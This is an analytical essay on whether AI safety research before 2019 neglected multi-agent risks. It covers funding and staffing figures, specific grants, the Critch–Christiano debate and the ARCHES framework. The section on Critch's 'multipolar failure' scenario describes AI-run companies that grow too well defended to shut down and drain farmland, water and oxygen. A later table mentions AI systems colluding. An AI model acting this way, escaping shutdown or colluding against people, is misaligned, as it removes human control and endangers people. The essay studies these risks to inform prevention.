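Requiring unanimity almost eliminates abuse but lets many dangerous projects continue. A majority vote does better than a single power on both counts, so effective enforcement doesn't require putting one party in charge. The advantage would be smaller if the powers shared interests or relied on the same faulty intelligence, because they would then make the same mistakes.

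The hardest case is a majority decision against one of the five. If the other four can force it to stop its project, their council is a final authority that a member can't escape by leaving. If they can't, the rules don't bind the states most able to build dangerous AI.

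## Money and staff before 2019

In 2014, MIRI in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford did nearly all the research labelled AI safety. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had programmes in the field. These organisations' budgets give a rough idea of how much effort went into making a world of many AI systems safe, although nobody at the time recorded spending on that separately.

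### Farquhar's estimates

In February 2017 Seb Farquhar, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated the field's spending in a guest post, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He also sorted the projects by type. One type was AI strategy, which asks how society should prepare for powerful AI, while technical research tries to make the systems themselves safe. The first row of the table gives his totals, and the second adds up his separate estimates for strategy projects:

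| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All AI safety** | $1.75m | $3.28m | $6.56m | $10.5m |
| **AI strategy** | $0.80m | $0.93m | $1.50m | $2.14m |
| **Strategy's share** | 46% | 28% | 23% | 20% |

Farquhar included organisations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk of superintelligent machines destroying humanity. If only part of an organisation's work had that aim, he counted the same share of its budget. He left out computer scientists who studied related problems for other reasons and people who worked on near-term AI policy.

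He tried to count money when people spent it, not when a funder announced it. For a round of grants the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, he assumed that recipients spent 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. For companies, he asked researchers how many people worked on safety and assumed each cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

Farquhar called his 2017 figures a very loose guess, and his earlier ones are also uncertain. Some of them can be checked:

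- GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute at about $1 million each, close to his total for 2014.
- He forecast that MIRI would spend $2.0 million in 2017, and MIRI (2017) later gave a figure of roughly $1.9 million.
- He entered $1.0 million for DeepMind's safety team in 2016, but most of the team joined at the very end of that year. If DeepMind spent only the $0.4 million he entered for 2015, strategy's share in 2016 was 25%.
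- His post says that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his separate estimates imply 61%. With growth of 20%, strategy's share would have been about 18%.
- His separate forecasts for 2017 add up to about $10.1 million, not $10.5 million, which would make strategy's share 21%.

These corrections change the share by a few percentage points, but it still falls steeply after 2014. It falls because spending on technical research rose almost fivefold between 2014 and 2016, from $0.95 million to about $4.65 million, while spending on strategy research nearly doubled. Farquhar thought strategy had lagged because funders and universities knew less about how to train people for it.

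### What the strategy money bought

The Future of Humanity Institute and the policy centre it ran with Cambridge accounted for all strategy spending in 2014 and 2015, and for $1.2 million of the $1.5 million in 2016. Strategy's share of spending therefore mainly reflects the size of one institute relative to the rest of the field.

The policy centre studied competition and cooperation among developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, one of the centre's workshops discussed whether countries could build advanced AI together, as they had built the International Space Station. Another covered international governance and surveillance. But the first workshop also covered many technical problems in controlling a single AI, and a joint project can lead to a singleton. Nobody recorded how the centre divided its time among these subjects.

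Eight smaller projects shared the remaining $0.3 million. Some had little to do with competition. Researchers at Cornell used the theory of computation to estimate how quickly AI might go from human to superhuman ability, and a Stanford project looked for the best tax policy during a transition to a fully automated economy. Another grant, to Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, paid for a model of which safety research to fund first. While working on it, Cotton-Barratt concluded that the model should separate futures in which one party gains a decisive strategic advantage from multipolar futures, in which nobody does.

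The strategy category was deliberately broad. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* lists discouraging arms races and studying the politics of AI under strategy, but also improving communication between research areas and deciding which problems deserve money. Strategy's share therefore includes a good deal of research that was not mitigation work.

### Four projects about several agents

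A narrower count includes only the projects on Farquhar's list whose titles suggest several interacting AI systems or collective decisions. There are four, all with grants from the Future of Life Institute. Together they spent about $0.26 million in 2016, or 4% of the total. Their descriptions show that some fit the subject much better than others.

The clearest case is a $200,000 grant to David Parkes at Harvard. The Future of Life Institute's *Mechanism Design for AI Architectures* describes a project that starts from a future with a "massive number of AIs" belonging to many firms, individuals and governments. Parkes proposed to use mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result for the group. The Future of Life Institute's *Training Artificial Intelligence to Compromise* explains that he changed how the AI systems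 receive rewards from their surroundings, so that each would gain by working with the others. This is mitigation work, although the proposal does not mention catastrophe.

Adrian Weller at Cambridge received $50,000 for a one-year study, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents*. The study would examine whether some AI agents could police others and report bad behaviour, perhaps by setting traps for them, and would use simple models of evolving agents to look for general conclusions. The proposal mentions potentially superintelligent machines, so the study is a small but direct test of the idea that AI systems could keep one another in check.

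Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan at the University of Michigan studied the danger that trading programs pose to financial markets. They planned to simulate many programs, search for weaknesses the programs could exploit, and use the results to design market rules and monitoring. The danger involves many systems, but the programs were already in use, and the feared result was a financial crisis. The project counts as mitigation work only if the definition includes systems far less powerful than those most AI safety researchers had in mind.

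Francesca Rossi's project at the University of Padova received $275,000 and is the least relevant case. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* describes groups of people and machines that must agree on decisions, for example in health care. Rossi wanted to build moral principles and safety limits into the machines and the procedure for combining everyone's preferences. That could help machines compromise, but the project was mainly about making joint decisions ethical, not about rival AI systems.

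Removing the doubtful projects one at a time has a large effect on the total:

| Projects counted | Spending in 2016 | Share of all AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| **All four** | $0.26m | 4.0% |
| **Without Padova** | $0.16m | 2.4% |
| **Without Padova or Michigan** | $0.09m | 1.4% |
| **Harvard only** | $0.07m | 1.1% |

The figures also depend on the assumption about when recipients spent their grants. Farquhar counted 37% of the Cambridge grant in 2016, but a one-year project may have spent nearly all of it by the end of that year. This would add about $30,000, or half a percentage point, to every row except the last.

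These percentages can't be added to strategy's share, because that share already includes Harvard and Michigan. All the strategy projects plus Padova and Cambridge total $1.62 million, or 25%. A more selective count of the four projects, the Oxford-Cambridge policy centre and a small group at Yale that studied the global politics of AI comes to $0.78 million, or 12%.

Titles are also an unreliable guide. A project at Berkeley used game theory to study how a machine can learn what a person wants. It involved two agents, but only one was an AI. Including the project would raise the share by two percentage points.

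### Why there were so few such grants

The Future of Life Institute funded few projects on interacting AI systems, though probably not for lack of money. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute awarded about $6.5 million to 37 researchers. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, contributed $1,186,000 of this. With this contribution, the institute could fund every proposal that the review panel considered among the strongest, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether few people proposed research on interacting AI systems or the panel preferred other subjects.

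The call for proposals may have influenced what people submitted. It gave four main examples of computer science topics: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification is right, protecting the system from tampering, and keeping it under human control. None of these mentions AI systems dealing with one another. The policy section was more relevant because it included the questions of whether outsiders could verify that developers were complying with a policy and whether anyone could enforce it. The Future of Life Institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy.

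### Work that the estimates miss

Neither share includes the cooperation research funded from MIRI's technical budget. One of the three main aims of MIRI's grant from the Future of Life Institute was to "overcome obstacles to flexible cooperation in multi-agent settings", and the programme's publications include Critch's paper on programs that read each other's code. The grant was only about $0.09 million of the 2016 total, but MIRI also had a general budget of $1.75 million.

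It is unknown how much of MIRI's budget went to work on cooperation between AI systems. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, so its budget came to roughly $250,000 per fellow. If one fellow had spent the whole year on cooperation, the narrow count would rise from 4% to about 8%.

MIRI's workshops are another rough measure. In early summer 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a series of talks and four workshops, which more than 50 people attended. Three two-day workshops covered how to understand AI systems, how to make them fail safely, and how to specify what people want from them. The fourth, on multi-agent dilemmas, had 17 participants and took up one of the seven workshop days, but it also considered how a single system affects its surroundings.

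The Foundational Research Institute, where Baumann and others worked on threats and bargaining, is not on Farquhar's list. Its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, planned to spend 318,188 Swiss francs on it in 2018 (about the same in dollars), which is more than the four projects spent in 2016. The foundation expected the institute to have the equivalent of five to nine full-time staff.

However, most of this money was not for research on conflict among AI systems. The plan for 2018 lists six research areas, two of them about ethics and population. The last area covers two questions, one of them about the risk that superintelligent AIs would cause suffering in conflicts. If the institute had divided its budget equally among the six areas, the last area would have received about 53,000 francs for both questions.

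The subject became more important to the institute at the end of the period. In its plans for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) named preventing conflicts involving AI systems as one of two areas where it particularly wanted progress. When a reader asked how its research differed from that of similar organisations, a representative mentioned a particular focus on such conflicts. The foundation expected to spend $925,000 and employ 12 people in 2019, but these figures covered fundraising and grants as well as research.

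Counting the experiments on learning agents at DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI could change the totals much more. Farquhar left out mainstream computer science because its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to obtain. At his rate of $300,000 per researcher, one person working on cooperation for a year in a company laboratory would cost more than the four projects spent in total. But many of the researchers who studied learning agents in social dilemmas had other aims, so their salaries would be a poor measure of concern about catastrophe.

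His list also omits Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which spent part of its annual budget of about £750,000 on AI. Adding the missing organisations would increase both the field's total and the amount for multi-agent work, so multi-agent work's share might not rise.

### How few people there were

At the end of 2016 the best-known technical teams were very small:

| Organisation | Safety researchers at the end of 2016 |
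|---|---|
| **MIRI** | 7 research fellows |
| **Google DeepMind** | 3–4 full-time equivalents |
| **OpenAI** | About 1.5 |
| **Google Brain** | About 0.5 |

These add up to 12 or 13 people, not counting university researchers with grants. In a group that small, one person changing subject could shift about 8% of the effort. A small percentage for multi-agent work may therefore reflect the choices of one or two people as much as any general policy.

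An organisation's relative size also depends on whether it is measured by money or staff. DeepMind's three or four safety researchers cost about $1 million a year by Farquhar's method, while the Foundational Research Institute planned to support at least five people on a third of that. Companies paid much more than non-profits. Farquhar pointed out that a researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI might cost ten times as much without doing ten times as much work. These companies mainly did technical research, so strategy's share of spending was probably smaller than its share of staff.

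Some strategy researchers hardly appear in the budgets. In early 2017, the Yale group on the global politics of AI worked mostly for little or no pay. Farquhar guessed that it spent about $20,000 in 2016 and would spend $100,000 in 2017. By 2018, Dafoe's new centre in Oxford had about as many people as the four technical teams had at the end of 2016, though those teams were also growing.

MIRI also planned to grow, though not mainly to study cooperation. In 2017 it set a goal of hiring about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It expected its budget to reach $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019 if it met that goal. By late November 2018, it had added two research staff. That month, MIRI (2018) listed a game-theoretic analysis of its method for reasoning under uncertainty among several recent results that it described as relatively small.

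### Larger grants from 2017

Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016 and soon became one of the field's largest funders. Its biggest grants were not for research on many AI systems. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists $30 million for OpenAI and $3.75 million for MIRI in 2017. The OpenAI grant was nearly three times what Farquhar expected the whole field to spend that year, and his estimate included only $0.45 million for OpenAI's safety researchers. Counting the whole grant as safety spending would be a mistake, and assigning a fixed part of it to multi-agent work would be even less justified.

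Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget with its grant. Most of the money was for the salaries of researchers, engineers and support staff, so it could pay for research on cooperation even though the grant was not made for that purpose.

Open Philanthropy wanted to support strategy but did not know how. Dewey, the organisation's programme officer for AI, explained the problem in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He divided the dangers into misalignment, where AI systems don't reliably do what their operators want, and strategic risks, which come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to AI. He thought the effective altruism community had historically paid less attention to strategic risks, which included arms races and pre-emptive conflict.

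Open Philanthropy could fund work on misalignment by giving money to professors of machine learning, who already had the necessary skills and could recruit students. Its largest academic grants went to groups under Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Work on strategy had no established academic field. It needed people who understood AI, international politics and the history of technology, and Dewey didn't know where to find them. He described the organisation's activities in strategy as "pretty scattered and experimental". They included support for the Future of Humanity Institute, a few trial grants to academics and others, and conversations with governments, think tanks and companies.

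The size of a grant can also be misleading, because not all of it immediately pays for research. The Oxford institute was spending about £1 million a year and planned to put £1 million of one general grant from Open Philanthropy, most of the total, into its reserves. This would raise them from about £327,000 to £1,327,000 and make the institute more secure. The rest would pay for new junior staff.

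AI policy received much more money in 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI and other security risks. That is $11 million a year, slightly more than Farquhar had forecast for the entire AI safety field in 2017. The grant doesn't show how much anyone spent on multi-agent dangers before 2019, and CSET's subject is much broader than those dangers.

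Funding for research on interactions among AI systems has since reached a similar scale. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered researchers up to $10 million to study the risks of large populations of AI agents with different owners. A single project can receive up to $1 million, almost four times what the Harvard, Michigan, Padova and Cambridge projects together spent in 2016.

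## Does the record answer the charge of neglect?

The neglect charge comes in several versions, and figures for money and staff bear on only some of them. Critics have made or implied four claims, and different evidence would refute each:

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| **Nobody considered dangers among many AI systems** | A few clear discussions from before 2019 |
| **Few people worked on them** | Staff and money comparable to those for work on single systems |
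| **Those who did mainly wanted to avoid a world of many systems** | A body of work that would leave several independent powers in place |
| **Technical alignment research left them out** | Technical work on several systems or owners by people concerned with AI safety |

To support the charge of neglect, a critic has to show both that few people worked on the dangers that arise among many AI systems and that more people should have.

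### Whether anyone considered the dangers

In 2017, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum came close to making the broadest claim. The writer compared the growing interest in AI safety to an availability cascade, in which a simple, striking idea spreads because people keep hearing it, and argued that nobody had shown that a single superintelligence was the most likely outcome. The writer reasoned that if one agent could not improve fast enough to outcompete all the others, three or four probably could not either, so superintelligence would be either widespread or out of reach.

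The essay described three dangers in a world of many powerful agents. An economy of copied human minds could be harshly competitive and unequal, evolution could favour beings that had lost most of what people value, and arms races could waste resources or start wars. According to the essay, only Hanson, Bostrom and the writer Andrés Gómez Emilsson seemed to have researched such outcomes, though the Foundational Research Institute had given the subject "a general nod".

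The essay's list was too short even in 2017, since it left out Shulman and Armstrong's work on arms control. The essay also counted MIRI among the organisations trying to make AI reliable, but didn't mention its work on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code. The claim that nobody considered the dangers is false, since Omohundro had proposed a constitution for many AIs in 2007, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about competing AI projects in 2008.

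A narrower claim, that the field's usual categories hid some of the dangers, has more support. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts tended to sort AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also consider structural risks, which arise when technology changes people's incentives or when existing incentives make the technology more dangerous.

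In such cases, changing one person's behaviour may make little difference. If AI helped governments find one another's hidden missiles, for example, even a peaceful government might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to stop. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they wanted to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

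The article appeared in mid-February 2019, and Dafoe's agenda had already distinguished accidents from systemic risks in 2018. Some researchers had therefore seen the problem, even if most discussions of AI policy left it out. Structural risk is also broader than the dangers that arise among many AI systems, since the Uber crash involved one AI and competition among people. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

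### How many people worked on them

The claim that few people worked on these dangers is correct. Projects whose titles suggested they involved several agents received about 4% of AI safety spending in 2016, and adding the most relevant policy groups raises the share to about 12%. But few people worked on AI safety of any kind. The main technical teams had 12 or 13 researchers, so 4% of them would be about half a person and 12% about one and a half.

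The 2017 essay also compared public attention using Amazon reviews. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had 319, while Hanson's *The Age of Em*, about a society of copied human minds, had 30. The comparison is unfair because *Superintelligence* came out two years earlier and includes a chapter on multipolar scenarios.

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored research areas by how neglected they were and how much they could help to prevent human extinction. A high neglect score means that an area had made too little technical progress, however much people talked about it. Four of the areas were:

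| Research area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | 5/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| **Preference learning** (inferring what people want) | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 |
| **Robustness** (coping with unfamiliar conditions) | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| **Agent foundations** (the theory of ideal agents) | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 |

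By these scores, multi-agent learning was no more neglected than preference learning in 2015, but it progressed much less over the next five years. Agent foundations was more neglected throughout, so neglect was not unique to multi-agent research. Critch expected multi-agent learning to do little for safety by itself, which makes its neglect less serious.

Critch called his scores entirely subjective. A reader who repeated the exercise from intuition gave preference learning 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, while Critch had given it 1. The scores are therefore better evidence of what a prominent critic believed than of how much the field had neglected each subject.

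### Whether researchers wanted a single power

The claim about motives fits some of the best-known people in the field. Yudkowsky argued openly for a singleton, and Bostrom set out its advantages at length. But only three of the nine coordination proposals compared earlier would clearly lead to a singleton, and most of the technical research would leave separate parties in place.

Expecting a singleton is also different from wanting one. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the strategy that seems to follow from expecting one, which is to work on alignment while trying to finish first, and to give up only as much safety as winning requires. Someone following that strategy has little use for research on how multiple AI systems could coexist. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed in their 2013 race model that the first AI would decide everything, yet they used the model to look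 for ways to make rivals more careful.

Even the 2017 essay, an early criticism of the focus on a single agent, seemed to accept that only some kind of singleton could stop competition from wearing away what people value. It expressed the hope that this singleton would be "a much more complex set of agents and institutions" than one superintelligence, which would still be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

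### What technical research covered

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made the claim about technical research. They classified problems by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, always putting the humans first. A stakeholder can be a person or an institution united enough to act like one. The examples here are illustrations:

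| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One stakeholder** | Single/single: a person with an assistant | Single/multi: a company running many agents |
| **Several stakeholders** | Multi/single: two countries sharing an AI | Multi/multi: rival companies' AIs in one market |

Critch and Krueger wrote that much of the technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had concentrated on single/single problems. They thought this inadequate because a single/single situation would be unlikely to last. Once one person could direct a powerful AI effectively, four things could happen:

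- Outsiders would want a share of control.
- The AI's creators might disagree about how to use it.
- The creators could make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups would try to build something similar.

A disaster might also result from the combined work of several teams. In one of their examples, a group runs a powerful AI system that lacks a crucial ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the first group's system finds the algorithm and becomes unstoppable. Each group could have checked its own work carefully and still missed the danger.

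The record mostly supports Critch and Krueger's description. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals and the 2016 workshops both concentrated on single systems. But some technical AI safety researchers did work on the subject. Critch himself studied cooperating programs and one AI with two owners, and Baumann worked on surrogate goals.

The research had other gaps besides dangers among many AI systems. Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed at length the possibility that AI could threaten human existence.

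Critch and Krueger's classification can also make early work on cooperation hard to find. Of the 29 research directions they recommend, 12 are single/single and only 4 are multi/multi. The 12 include research on games in which players can see each other's source code, which they classify as a way for one person to control one system. Anyone who counted only multi/multi research would miss some of the most developed early theory about cooperation between AI systems.

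### Whether cooperation could wait

An alignment researcher who replied to the 2017 essay thought it unlikely that a single superintelligence would dominate, and expected there to be many. Alignment would still matter, because every owner would want a system that did as intended. Alignment would also be harder, because aligned systems would have to compete with unaligned ones unless new institutions protected them. On this view, researchers can study one system without assuming that only one will exist.

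The essay's answer was that groups with good intentions can still end up fighting, because they fear one another or because each overuses a shared resource. If no AI quickly became dominant, people could also test many prototypes and discard the bad ones, which would make some research on single systems less useful.

Christiano later discussed the question with Critch. He agreed that important problems would remain after people learned to align single systems, but he expected aligned systems to help solve them. If he was right, it might have been correct to devote only a small share of early research to cooperation.

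Critch and Krueger considered historical evidence on both sides. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, which suggests that people can coordinate once a danger becomes clear. But the stock market crash of May 2010, in which competing trading programs interacted unexpectedly, happened within minutes. Critch and Krueger did not predict which example AI would resemble, and they recommended preparing as a precaution.

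Critch gave a more detailed argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a March 2021 post that heads Raemon and Dakara's list of writing on multipolar scenarios. In his scenario, companies hand more of their management to AI because automated companies make deals faster. Those in materials, construction, property and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people. By the time everyone is certain that they don't, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

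Critch blamed a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a pattern that continues regardless of which agents take part. In this story, the process is competitive pressure to produce.

Christiano objected that the story seemed to depend on misaligned AI after all. He argued that an aligned company would also automate and grow as fast as it could, but would still use its wealth as its shareholders wished. If oxygen was running out, its AI would try to secure more, and an aligned chief executive would explain the danger to the board and ask for help avoiding it.

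Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it is unsafe to treat 0.9999 as 1. If a system makes each decision correctly with that probability, it has a 37% chance of making 10,000 independent decisions without a mistake. For a million decisions, the chance is practically zero.

Competition could also make alignment worse. At first, the automated chief executive in Critch's story regularly consults the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to go ahead without them, even if it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that they all keep the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

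Much of the dispute is about how large a competitive disadvantage alignment would be. Critch agreed with Christiano that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. When companies grow quickly, a small difference in the disadvantage can matter a great deal. If a company doubles in size every month, a rival that starts at the same size but grows at a 1% lower rate, because it spends a little on people, will be 92% as large after a year. A rival that takes two months to double, because it keeps consulting its board, will be less than 2% as large.

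The researcher Vanessa Kosoy summarised Critch's argument in five steps:

1. Making an AI system more aligned costs it some capability.
2. In a competitive market, systems that can't cooperate must sacrifice alignment or go out of business.
3. Systems that can cooperate will make deals that let them stay aligned.
4. These deals benefit everyone who makes them, so developers will want cooperative systems once they know how to build them.
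5. Research that provides this knowledge will therefore prevent a catastrophe.

Kosoy thought the argument had merit but saw a weakness in it. Even if the first aligned AI systems were not cooperative, their owners could ask them to design systems that were. The first systems might also choose to become cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would too.

Some earlier research suggests that relying on this would be risky, because a design that looks friendly, such as CUPOD, can lead to mutual defection. AI systems might solve such problems for their owners, but they would need to do so before they started competing, and competition would discourage the owners from waiting.

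### When a small share is too small

How much effort the subject deserved also depends on what others would have done. Critch argued that large technology companies have commercial reasons to make their systems do what the companies want, so an extra researcher could achieve more by working on bargaining and governance. He would change his mind if those companies stopped trying. The same reasoning can justify the subject's small share of effort before 2019, because DeepMind and Facebook were already paying for experiments on cooperation between learning agents.

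A simple model shows what a critic would have to prove. Assume that doubling the effort on a subject always brings the same amount of progress, however much effort it already receives. If research on many agents has a share w of the total importance and receives a share x of the effort, the value of all the research is:

w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x)

This is highest when w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), that is, when x = w. A 4% share was therefore right for someone who gave the subject 4% of the importance, but only a fifth of the right share for someone who gave it 20%. Importance here means the value of doing the work early, so it excludes anything that later AI systems could do just as well.

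According to Kosoy, the choice depends mainly on how difficult each kind of research is, how quickly it would progress anyway, whether one must come first, and how bad the future would be if AI served only a small group. Kosoy was not convinced that alignment with society as a whole should be the main focus.

There is a good case for starting with single systems, since owners can't make reliable agreements through AI systems they don't control. But much of the early theory of cooperation did not depend on solving alignment. Critch, for example, proved his theorem about cooperating programs without knowing how to give an AI human values. The record shows that work on many systems was a small share of safety research before 2019, and it is plausible but unproven that this share was too small.

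### What later work found

Research on the subject grew after 2018. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out an agenda for avoiding conflict between advanced AI systems, using ideas from international relations, game theory and machine learning. In 2025 researchers from 30 universities and other organisations published a report on the risks from interacting AI agents and considered these risks still under-explored.

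They identified three kinds of failure and seven factors that can contribute to them. Early researchers had anticipated many of these, though often only in outline:

| Danger in the 2025 report | Work before 2019 |
|---|---|
| **Failure to coordinate despite shared goals** | Little in the safety literature, which mostly assumed conflicting goals |
| **Conflict** | Race models, treaty proposals, social dilemmas and research on threats |
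| **Collusion** | A few warnings, such as Sotala and Yampolskiy's that similar AIs might coordinate easily |
| **Unequal information** | The 2013 race model |
| **Network effects** | Bostrom's warning that systems with the same code may share a flaw |
| **Selection pressures** | Bostrom's argument about harmful evolution |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | The Michigan project on trading programs |
| **Lack of commitment and trust** | Detailed theory about programs that read each other's code |
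| **Groups that behave like a new agent** | Very little |
| **Security among many agents** | Proposals by Miller, Drexler and Peterson for secure software |

Early researchers were less successful at predicting what the agents would be like. Most of their theories describe agents that have clear goals and choose whatever serves those goals best. Today's agents are mostly language models, which pick up habits from their training.

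In one of the 2026 experiments, the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested behaved roughly as the early theories would predict, cooperating much more when contracts or mediators were available. But in another, by Huynh and colleagues, most models kept contributing even when there was no risk to prevent. Treaties and contracts work largely by changing incentives, so they may have little effect on agents that don't respond to incentives.

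These findings can't settle whether early researchers should have done more, because nobody knows what they would have discovered. Surrogate goals offer evidence for both sides. The first experiment on them used language models that did not exist when Baumann proposed the idea, so extra funding in 2017 could not have made it possible. But that funding could have paid someone to develop the general theory, which did not appear until 2021.
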